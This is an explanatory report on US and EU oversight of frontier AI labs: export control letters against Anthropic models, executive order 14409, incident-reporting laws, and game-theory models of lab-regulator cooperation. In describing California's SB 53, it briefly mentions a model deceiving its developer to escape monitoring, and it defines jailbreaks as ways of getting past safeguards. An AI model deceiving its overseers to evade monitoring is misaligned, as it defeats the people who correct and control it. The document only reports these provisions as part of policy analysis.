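# Cooperation and refusal: how frontier AI labs' dealings with government shape oversight in a crisis

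## What can a government demand of an AI lab in an emergency?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. During 2026 the US government began treating their newest models as a national security matter, mainly because the models can find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Congress has passed no law requiring labs to get permission before releasing a model. Officials who want a model restricted quickly therefore either ask the lab to do it or use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as controlling chip exports or managing military procurement.

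An informal request is a government demand with no binding legal order behind it. Officials often make one by phone and set a deadline of hours or days. A formal order is issued under a named legal power and carries penalties for disobedience. A lab may lawfully refuse an informal request, but officials may then issue an order, and a judge generally has little to review until they do.

A lab can respond to a government's demand in four ways. It can comply on the officials' timetable. It can bargain, for instance by offering to restrict one feature or one group of customers, or by handing over test results in exchange for a few more days. It can ask for a formal order and promise to act once it has one. It can also refuse. Labs can mix these answers, and one that starts by bargaining may refuse by the end of the same weekend.

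A lab's posture is how it usually deals with regulators, including how early it shares information, how it answers requests, and whether it contests them in private, in public or in court. An oversight outcome is the result of a dispute, and it has four parts: how fast and how broad the restriction is, its legal form, what the government learns about the model, and what outsiders such as courts, legislators and rival labs can see. Improving one part can worsen another. A government may get a dangerous model taken offline within the hour by phone, but the call may leave no document for a congressional committee to examine. A published rule, which everyone can read and dispute, can take a year to write.

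### Who makes the demands

Several parts of the executive branch can plausibly call a lab, and their powers differ widely. The Commerce Department matters most in an emergency because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot restrict frontier models but tests them by agreement with the labs. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, that let CAISI evaluate models before and after release.

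The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, gained a large role in June 2026, when President Trump put its director in charge of deciding which models warrant special attention. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical staff considering federal jobs. The choice of agency affects what outsiders can see. Citing press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, US Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House in a letter to let publication continue where possible.

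The National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advise and coordinate within the White House. Neither issues export licences, but a call from either carries weight in the White House, where power is "somewhat informal", as Horizon puts it. In October 2026 Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its other members. The task force also follows up a voluntary accord with six companies, whose first deadlines, including one for hiring an outside auditor, fall on 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

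The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, deals with labs mainly as a customer. It can write conditions into its contracts and exclude a supplier from them.

BIS can do the most to a model already on the market, but it has no role in the executive order that was supposed to organise the government's dealings with frontier labs. The office that contacts a lab may therefore lack the powers that the lab is worried about.

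### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) carries the full text of that order, number 14409. The order centers on "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that Trump left to officials. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

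A lab that takes part can ask the government whether a model still under development falls into the category. If it does, the lab can give the government access, under conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The lab can work with officials to choose these partners, who get the model early. Several press accounts wrongly describe the period as 30 days before public release, which understates how early the government would see a model.

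Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly withholds any authority to create a mandatory licence or preclearance. But Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objected that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all".

The order is less clear about who may share the results. Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence reserves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Budd reads this as giving the director control over sharing as well. The phrase seems more naturally to cover only the threshold, since that is the only determination the preceding sentence calls for. A lab has no right to see the assessment of its own model under either reading.

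Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the administration would disclose the classified threshold to developers and researchers only as it saw fit. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were, and its source said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A smaller lab could therefore be close to the threshold without knowing it.

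The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days prove too short to find the risks. The order's closing provisions also give labs reason for caution, because they leave every agency's existing legal powers intact and create no right that a company can enforce against the government. A lab that hands over a model early therefore has no legal assurance that Commerce will not restrict the model a month later.

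The government also backs the voluntary route with a threat. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that companies now know that if they do not follow the order's pathway, the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models (S&P Global, 2026).

### The export control letter

The quickest of those tools is the "is informed" letter. Export controls normally work from public lists of items, destinations and buyers, but in this letter the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. When Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied partly on section 744.22 of the export regulations. As published, that section applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence use or user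 in China, Russia or one of several other countries. It sets no test for what makes a risk unacceptable, and officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Commerce also invoked a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

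The letter takes effect immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it lets BIS avoid the delay of notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers objections before the rule takes effect. BIS also does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Kessler confirmed that no such review preceded the June letter. Wilfully disobeying the letter is a crime under the 2018 Act, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

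Commerce had used these letters before, mostly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) finds that the method is not new but that its breadth is unprecedented. The breadth comes partly from how AI services work. Under the "deemed export" rule, US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. An order to exclude foreign nationals therefore covers foreign users in Ohio as well as Shanghai, and the lab's own foreign engineers. A lab that cannot sort its customers by nationality has to switch the model off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June letter the first known use of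 export controls against a particular frontier model.

Lawyers disagree about whether the power extends that far, because they disagree about whether someone who sends a prompt over the internet and receives a reply has received an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that put remote use of cloud software outside the controls. It also points to a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had this authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or its source code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

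Rozenshtein is more receptive and finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might count when they help someone build a cyberweapon. Commerce could also argue that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. These arguments give Commerce a fair case for controlling weights, and perhaps some dangerous outputs, but a much weaker case for banning all foreign access.

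A lab that thinks the letter unlawful has few ways to challenge it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* allows an appeal, with some exceptions, to the under secretary who runs the bureau, and the bureau's filing rules give a company 45 days to file it. In the June case, the under secretary would have been reconsidering a letter signed by his superior, the Commerce secretary. Companies usually challenge arbitrary agency decisions in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, but a provision of the U.S. Code exempts export control functions from most of that Act, including its chapter on judicial review. That leaves mainly claims that officials exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada brought such a suit in June. Commerce has as much discretion over ending a control as over starting one.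 It lifted the Anthropic restrictions at the end of June on conditions and kept the option of reimposing them, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Without a technical test, Commerce could justify a letter to any lab it chose if a working jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, is sufficient grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* cites a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute described finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

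### Supply-chain risk and the Defense Production Act

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it shuts the supplier out of certain government work. Two statutes provide for it. One, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the defense secretary exclude a company from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, if there is a risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert such a system. The secretary needs a recommendation from senior procurement and information officials, must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. If the secretary also limits disclosure of the reasons, the company cannot protest the contract decision in the usual way, but it can still bring a constitutional claim in a federal district court.

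Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, gives the heads of civilian and military agencies a similar power. The agency normally notifies the company and gives it 30 days to respond. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, the agency may act first and give notice afterwards. The company then has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, which can set the decision aside if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional or without substantial support in the record. This is much more review than an export control letter allows, and the sanction is narrower. A designated lab loses government customers, and contractors who serve them, but can still sell to everyone else. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026.

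The Defense Production Act of 1950 mostly helps the government obtain products rather than restrict them. Its first title lets the president require a company to accept government orders that promote the national defence and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Officials could use it to obtain a model or computing time that a lab did not want to supply. They would struggle to use it to withdraw a model from the public, because the Act permits control over general civilian distribution only after a finding that a material is scarce and essential to defence. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. It is unsettled whether a lab's restrictions on military use count as such terms.

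A separate part of the Act lets the government compel information from industry. Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required labs to report large training runs and safety test results, and Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. Penalties under the Act are modest, at up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and a company can challenge an order in federal court. The Act also protects a company from damages when obeying an order makes it break another contract, so a lab with worried customers has reason to prefer a formal order to an informal request, even if it intends to comply. Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Congress's long 2018 extension expired in September 2025, leaving them dependent on shorter renewals, so a lab's lawyers would first need to check that the relevant power was in force.

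### Standing duties to report

Officials decide when to use any of these emergency powers. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have instead specified in advance which incidents labs must report and how quickly.

| Law | Deadline and recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
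| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, to the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay", to the European Commission's AI Office | Duty in force since 2 August 2025; Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its "critical safety incidents" include death or injury caused by the theft of model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. In Europe, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents.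 The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

These laws change how an exchange between a lab and government begins. A lab that must report within 15 days need not worry that volunteering bad news will look like weakness, and officials need not guess whether silence means that nothing happened. The laws help less in an emergency like the one in June 2026. Apart from the deception clause, SB 53 covers only incidents in which harm has already occurred, and the European definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. In most cases, finding a jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited does not start a reporting deadline. Neither state law gives officials a general power to withdraw a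 model when they receive a report, but the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that fails to comply.

The American duties also have an uncertain future. Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) set out a national policy intended to limit state regulation of AI. It also created a litigation task force to challenge state laws, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would temporarily override some of those laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

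At the federal level, the Super Intelligence Force warned labs in October 2026 that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is to build a system for labs to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That system would cover unexploited jailbreaks, which the state laws mostly miss. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and a lab that finds such a jailbreak still has to judge for itself how soon federal officials expect to hear about it.

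## Why would a lab and a regulator cooperate when each can exploit the other?

A lab that tells officials about a flaw in its model may get an export control letter in return. Officials who accept a lab's assurance that it has fixed the flaw may learn later that it has not. Factories and their inspectors have had the same problem for much longer. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, the political scientist Scholz (1984) analysed it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions.

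Scholz asked why firms do not take more advantage of lenient inspectors. Chester Bowles, who helped run price controls in the United States during the Second World War, had suggested that about 20 per cent of firms obey any rule, 5 per cent always disobey, and the other 75 per cent obey if they believe the government will punish the 5 per cent. Scholz showed that a purely selfish firm could behave like Bowles's 75 per cent if it expected to deal with the same regulator again.

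### The four outcomes

The example is an air pollution agency and a manufacturer. The firm can comply or evade. The agency can cooperate by enforcing flexibly and accepting other ways to reach the goal, or it can deter by enforcing every rule to the letter. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the annual pollution cut and the firm's annual cost.

| | Agency cooperates | Agency deters |
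|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Voluntary compliance: 100 tons, $2 million | Harassment: 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | Opportunism: 50 tons, $1 million | Legal battles: 75 tons, $3 million |

Scholz based the figures for voluntary compliance and legal battles on two California cases. In one district a firm changed its production process and cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, for much less money. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could. Fines, litigation and delayed modernisation probably took its costs above $3 million a year.

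The other two outcomes are hypothetical. Under opportunism, the agency accepts the firm's own method and the firm misleads the agency about the results. Under harassment, the firm pays for its own method and the agency then insists on the scrubber as well. All the numbers are rough illustrations, and Scholz left measuring them for real industries to later research.

A lab complies when it volunteers a newly found jailbreak and works on a fix, and officials cooperate when they give it time to finish. If officials respond to the report by forcing the model off the market, that is the equivalent of harassment. A lab that promises a fix but quietly leaves the model unchanged is committing the equivalent of opportunism.

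In a single encounter, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whether the agency cooperates (it pays $1 million instead of $2 million) or deters ($3 million instead of $4 million). The agency cuts 25 more tons by deterring, whatever the firm does. Both sides therefore end up in legal battles, with 75 tons cut and the firm paying $3 million, although voluntary compliance would have been better for both. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

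The firm and agency that did cooperate in California knew that each could exploit the other. The firm had to develop its method without formal approval, and the agency had to consent without knowing how accurate the firm's estimates were. The firm reported its progress in formal letters, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

### How much the future has to matter

Cooperation becomes possible when the two sides expect to meet again. Scholz's agency uses tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, so the agency deters any firm that evaded in the previous round and cooperates with the rest. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs. Its reputation has since slipped. It came fourteenth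 of 50 in the later tournament that most closely copied Axelrod's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Whether tit-for-tat persuades a firm to comply depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. Scholz measures this with w, the chance of another round multiplied by the present value of a dollar paid one round from now. Against a tit-for-tat agency, a firm that always complies pays $2 million each round, for a total of 2/(1 − w) in millions. A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first round and $3 million in every later round, for a total of 1 + 3w/(1 − w), which equals (1 + 2w)/(1 − w). Complying is therefore cheaper when w is above one half.

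The firm could also alternate, evading in one round and complying in the next to win back the agency's leniency. It would then pay 1, 4, 1, 4 and so on. Over each pair of rounds it would pay 1 + 4w, compared with 2 + 2w for steady compliance, and the threshold is again one half. Scholz's general condition also covers a firm that has just evaded and is deciding whether to return to compliance:

w > the larger of (t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p)

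Here t is the firm's payoff from evading a cooperative agency, r from voluntary compliance, p from legal battles and s from harassment, with costs written as negative numbers. The same formula also gives one half for the agency, (125 − 100)/(100 − 50). If a dollar next round is worth as much as a dollar now, each side has reason to cooperate as long as it thinks another encounter is more likely than not. Scholz puts w at about 0.8 for a typical corporation, assuming a 20 per cent cost of capital and a relationship almost certain to continue.

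A crisis can make evasion more tempting, because officials with only hours to act have less time to check what a lab tells them. Suppose a crisis cuts the cost of successful evasion from $1 million to $0.5 million. Alternating now costs 0.5 + 4w over two rounds, and the threshold rises to three quarters. A firm with a w of 0.8 would still comply, but only just. If the chance of another encounter fell to 90 per cent, its w would be 0.72 and it would do better to evade. At the original payoffs, evasion would be the better choice only if that chance fell below about 63 per cent.

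The threshold also depends on what the agency asks for. In Scholz's second example, based on workplace safety, the threshold is 0.67. It rises to 0.92 if the agency expects cooperative firms to spend about 1.6 per cent more, and falls to 0.23 if flexible enforcement lets them meet the goal 10 per cent more cheaply. By this reasoning, officials who let a lab repair one feature in its own way can win its cooperation with much less prospect of future dealings than officials who want the whole model withdrawn.

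Raising the penalty by the same amount for every firm does not change the threshold for cooperation, because that threshold depends only on how differently the agency treats cooperative and evasive firms. An agency that sends every lab the same threatening letter, whatever its record, gives none of them a reason to cooperate.

### One misread move

So far, both sides have seen each other's moves correctly. Suppose instead that the firm complies in round 1 but the agency wrongly concludes that it evaded, and both follow strict tit-for-tat from then on.

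| Round | Firm | Agency | Pollution cut | Firm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies, but the agency thinks it evaded | Cooperates | 100 tons | $2 million |
| 2 | Complies | Deters | 125 tons | $4 million |
| 3 | Evades in retaliation | Cooperates | 50 tons | $1 million |
| 4 | Complies | Deters in retaliation | 125 tons | $4 million |

Rounds 3 and 4 then repeat. The agency's average falls from 100 tons to 87.5, and the firm's average cost rises from $2 million to $2.5 million. Neither side has broken its own rule, and each can point to a real injury by the other. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and it could just as easily push them into permanent legal battles. If mistakes keep happening at random, the four outcomes become equally common in the long run, and the averages are again 87.5 tons and $2.5 million.

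Making errors rarer does not solve the problem. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare. When errors are rare, a quarrel takes longer to start but also longer to end.

### How much forgiveness the payoffs allow

Molander's remedy is to let some offences go. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later named the strategy generous tit-for-tat. A player who uses it always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers a defection with cooperation some of the time. The largest safe probability of forgiving is

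the smaller of 1 − (t − r)/(r − s) and (r − p)/(t − p)

The first expression removes the gain from cheating once and then behaving, and the second removes the gain from cheating every time. Both equal one half at Scholz's original payoffs, for the agency and for the firm. If both sides forgive half of the offences they see, there is a one in sixteen chance that a misread move leads to four retaliations in a row. Sigmund (1998) explains in *The Social Life of Automata* that the forgiveness has to be random, because the other side could exploit a regular pattern. A lab that knew officials overlooked every second lapse would plan its lapses around that pattern.

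The limit on the agency's forgiveness depends on the firm's payoffs, because the firm might exploit it. If a crisis cuts the cost of evading to $0.5 million, the limit falls from 50 to 25 per cent. These limits give future rounds full weight. With a w of 0.8, they fall to about 38 per cent in normal times and 6 per cent in the crisis. Officials can therefore safely forgive less in an emergency, when they also have less time to check whether they have misread the lab.

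Nowak and Sigmund tested such strategies in simulated populations where successful strategies spread. In their first simulations, most populations ended with everyone defecting. When the starting mix included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, that strategy drove out the exploiters, and generous tit-for-tat then replaced it. In a second set, players could also respond to their own last move, and 90 per cent of the runs reached steady cooperation. Most of those runs ended with a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

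Pavlov is a worrying model for a regulator. If an agency using it cracked down by mistake on a firm that always complies, it would see a good result, 125 tons, and keep cracking down. Scholz's payoffs are also a borderline case for Pavlov. Sigmund shows that the strategy is stable when twice the reward for cooperation exceeds the sum of the temptation and punishment payoffs, and for the agency both equal 200.

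Forgiveness stops helping as the error rate approaches one half, because a player's moves then carry almost no information and the best reply is to defect every time. A simulation by Peter Kollock seemed to confirm that stinginess helps when errors are common, although other researchers objected that its strategies were unrepresentative.

### How well the game fits a crisis

The firm in Scholz's model can only comply or evade, and it hides its evasion. A lab that openly refuses a request, or asks for a formal order and promises to obey it, does neither. Officials who follow tit-for-tat still have to treat that answer as compliance or evasion. If they treat it as evasion, they punish the lab for cheating even though it was open with them.

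Emergencies are also rare, while the matches in Axelrod's tournaments lasted about 200 rounds. Routine dealings partly make up for this. Scholz notes that each inspector at the US workplace safety agency, which had a reputation for strictness, was responsible for 1,515 sites, compared with 63 at a more cooperative California dairy regulator. Frontier labs are few, and officials deal with them often over testing and release dates. These dealings have much smaller stakes, though, and a smooth release next spring may not outweigh the loss from withdrawing a flagship model now. A firm close to bankruptcy cares little about later rounds.

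The number of rounds also has to be uncertain. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. Real people do not reason that far ahead. In long games with a known end, they behave much as they do in open-ended games until the final few rounds.

In Scholz's example, the threat of evasion protects the firm. If the firm always complied, the agency would have no reason to hold back, because it would cut 125 tons by deterring and only 100 by cooperating. A lab that ignores an export control letter commits a crime. It can lawfully retaliate by suing or by withholding things it does not have to give, such as early access and internal test results. These threats deter officials only if they value what they would lose. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the defence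 under secretary, said that export controls can keep labs in line and that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was off the table (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

Game theorists call permanent exclusion a trigger strategy. Scholz concedes that it discourages minor cheating but points out that a permanently blacklisted firm has no reason to reform. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2012) found that unforgiving strategies earn less than forgiving ones when players are patient and mistakes are rare.

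An agency can also exploit cooperative firms gradually. Scholz imagines one with $10,000 to spend on 100 firms, which spends $80 on each complier and $100 on each evader. When 40 firms comply, the agency has $800 left over, which it can use to scrutinise every firm more closely. As more firms comply, scrutiny of compliers rises until the agency spends $100 on each of them, as it once did on each evader. Any firm that then stops complying attracts far more attention than it would have before, so no firm wants to be the first. The firms could stop this by resisting together, but each would rather let the others resist. A government that answered every concession from the labs with a larger request could produce the same result.

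Tit-for-tat also requires each side to remember the other's last move. Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of its parent agency took over as acting director (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, had left in under a week. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian account of Fall's resignation, cites Washington Post sources who said that the administration pushed Burns out over past work at Anthropic. A new official may not know what a lab did for the last one, especially if the lab and that official dealt with each other by phone. The prospect of turnover can also discourage cooperation. In Scholz's model, a firm that expects cooperation to stop benefiting it after some future date will stop cooperating before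 then.

The game assumes that by the end of each round both sides know what the other did. Scholz treats doubt about this as equivalent to a longer wait between rounds. If an agency needs two years instead of one to find out, a w of 0.8 falls to 0.64, which is still above the ordinary threshold of one half but below the crisis threshold of three quarters. Doubt also undermines what Sigmund calls contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player who has defected by mistake ends the quarrel by accepting one round of punishment without retaliating. This depends on the player knowing about the mistake. If the two sides disagree about what happened, both keep punishing, each believing it is justified.

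The June 2026 dispute may have begun with such a disagreement. In Nolan (2026), *The week that changed AI*, a source familiar with Anthropic described a 90-minute deadline with no earlier warning, while in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". *Playing repeated games with large language models* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to resume cooperation after a defection if they had heard that other players sometimes make mistakes. In the simulations of *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, forgiveness lasts when apologies are sincere, which in practice means that the apologizer gives something up. A lab might meet that test by adding a safeguard that slows its own product.

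Scholz's model has one agency, but a lab deals with several. If the agencies act as one, a quarrel with one carries over to the rest. Nolan reports that an earlier fight over a Pentagon contract had already deepened hostility to Anthropic among the administration's technology officials. If the agencies act separately, the goodwill a lab earns with CAISI's testers may not help it at the export control bureau. In both cases, the lab has trouble telling which of its actions officials are responding to.

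Politics can also change the agency's payoffs. If leniency wins an agency enough political support, it does best to be lenient whatever the firm does, and the firm does best to evade. Public anger pushes the other way, and Scholz warns that agencies under pressure to show results after a well-publicised catastrophe are likely to crack down on all firms, regardless of past cooperation. Under the original payoffs, this takes little pressure. If public credit for toughness is worth 12.5 tons of pollution to the agency, its threshold for cooperating rises from one half to three quarters. At 25 tons the threshold reaches one, and the agency gains nothing from cooperating, however often it expects to meet the firm again.

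## Does answering cooperation with leniency and defiance with force work?

Scholz's model gives a regulator two moves and assumes that firms care only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, kept tit-for-tat as the basic strategy but gave the regulator a range of sanctions and the firm a mixture of motives. In their approach, called responsive regulation, a regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only when a firm does not respond. They drew on Braithwaite's interviews with executives and his observation of inspections in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes.

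### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged sanctions in an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base and loss of the right to operate at the top. The width of each level shows how often the regulator uses it. The regulator moves up a level when a firm fails to comply and back down when the firm reforms. Their example would suit workplace safety or nursing homes, and they expected other fields to need other sanctions. The table compares the pyramid with what US federal officials can do when a frontier lab turns down an informal request.

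| Rung | Sanction in the example | Federal options against the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | Persuasion | Phone calls and talks about voluntary testing |
| 2 | Warning letter | Warning that a formal order may follow |
| 3 | Civil fine | None, because declining is lawful |
| 4 | Criminal prosecution | None, unless the lab disobeys a formal order |
| 5 | Plant shutdown or suspended licence | Export control letter, which can force a model off the market |
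| 6 (top) | Permanent loss of licence | No licence to revoke, but Commerce can keep its controls in place |

If a lab ignores an official's warning, the official has to jump from the second rung of the enforcement ladder to the fifth. The Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier does not fill this gap, because the law ties that power to the risk of sabotage, not to a refusal.

A second pyramid applies to whole industries. Government starts by letting an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the government ratifies and enforces them. The next steps are ordinary regulation with discretionary punishment, then with automatic punishment. Trade associations have a reason to discipline a misbehaving member, because its conduct could bring stricter rules for everyone. The voluntary framework for frontier models is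 near the base of this pyramid, and when Kessler reminded Congress that his bureau has other tools, he signaled that the government could move to stricter regulation.

### Why keep a severe sanction in reserve?

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that most executives want both to make money and to behave responsibly, and that which motive is stronger changes from moment to moment. A regulator that only persuades will be exploited when the profit motive is stronger. One that mostly punishes insults people who were trying to comply, spends its budget in court, and teaches firms to look for loopholes, which it then has to close with ever more specific rules.

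They illustrate their solution with a taxpayer called Smith. Smith thinks of a way to cheat, remembers that the tax office could cause trouble, and drops the idea before calculating any odds. Smith then recalls being an honest taxpayer. Later an auditor finds an innocent mistake in Smith's return, treats it as fraud and threatens punishment. This direct threat destroys the honesty that the remote threat had supported, and Smith fights back.

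They predicted from this that the more severe the top sanction, the more business the regulator can settle at the base. They took encouragement from a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group of "benign big guns", agencies that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks, and the broadcasting tribunal could revoke a station's licence. Braithwaite concedes in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency captured by industry would also leave its powers unused.

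The pyramid should also help a regulator learn more. Inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders got information that tough-looking ones did not, and staff in American and Australian nursing homes gave inspectors a useful tip-off on nearly every inspection. Informants acted partly from conscience and partly from fear of being punished themselves, so an agency that never punished would get fewer tip-offs. One nursing home administrator told Braithwaite that without inspectors "we'd have no power with the proprietor". Safety staff at an AI lab might likewise use a regulator to win arguments with their managers.

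One finding from Braithwaite's fieldwork also fits the theory poorly. Where the authorities never prosecuted, and so posed almost no threat, profit-making nursing homes often still agreed to costly changes because the law required them or because the inspector had persuaded the homes to make them.

### What inspections and fines change

Much of the American evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Scholz (1991), in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, compared enforcement across states and found that it reduced injury rates more where the agency cooperated with firms. The people the policy was meant to benefit nevertheless opposed cooperation and sabotaged it. Scholz attributes this partly to the fact that outsiders cannot always supervise the strategies that work best.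 Legislators who cannot see what officials and a lab agree by phone may likewise prefer a blunter rule they can check.

Scholz and Gray, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, tracked injuries and inspections at 6,842 manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985. They found that inspecting a plant reduced its accidents, and so did the plant's knowing that similar plants were being inspected. They predicted that 10 per cent more inspections with penalties would cut accidents by 2 per cent. The chance of a penalty and the size of the penalty had different effects, whereas they would matter equally if firms simply weighed expected costs. Injury rates tended to correct themselves over a few years, so a plant that improves after an inspection might have improved anyway.

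A later study by the same two researchers found that inspections with a penalty reduced injuries by 22 per cent and lost workdays by 20 per cent, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015). Other early studies of OSHA found little effect, and one found a significant effect in only one of the two years it covered. The pollution studies in the review are more consistent. Each inspection cut discharges from American pulp and paper mills by about 20 per cent, and a Canadian study found a 28 per cent cut. Another study of the industry found that one additional fine lowered the chance of a violation across the state by 64 per cent the following year.

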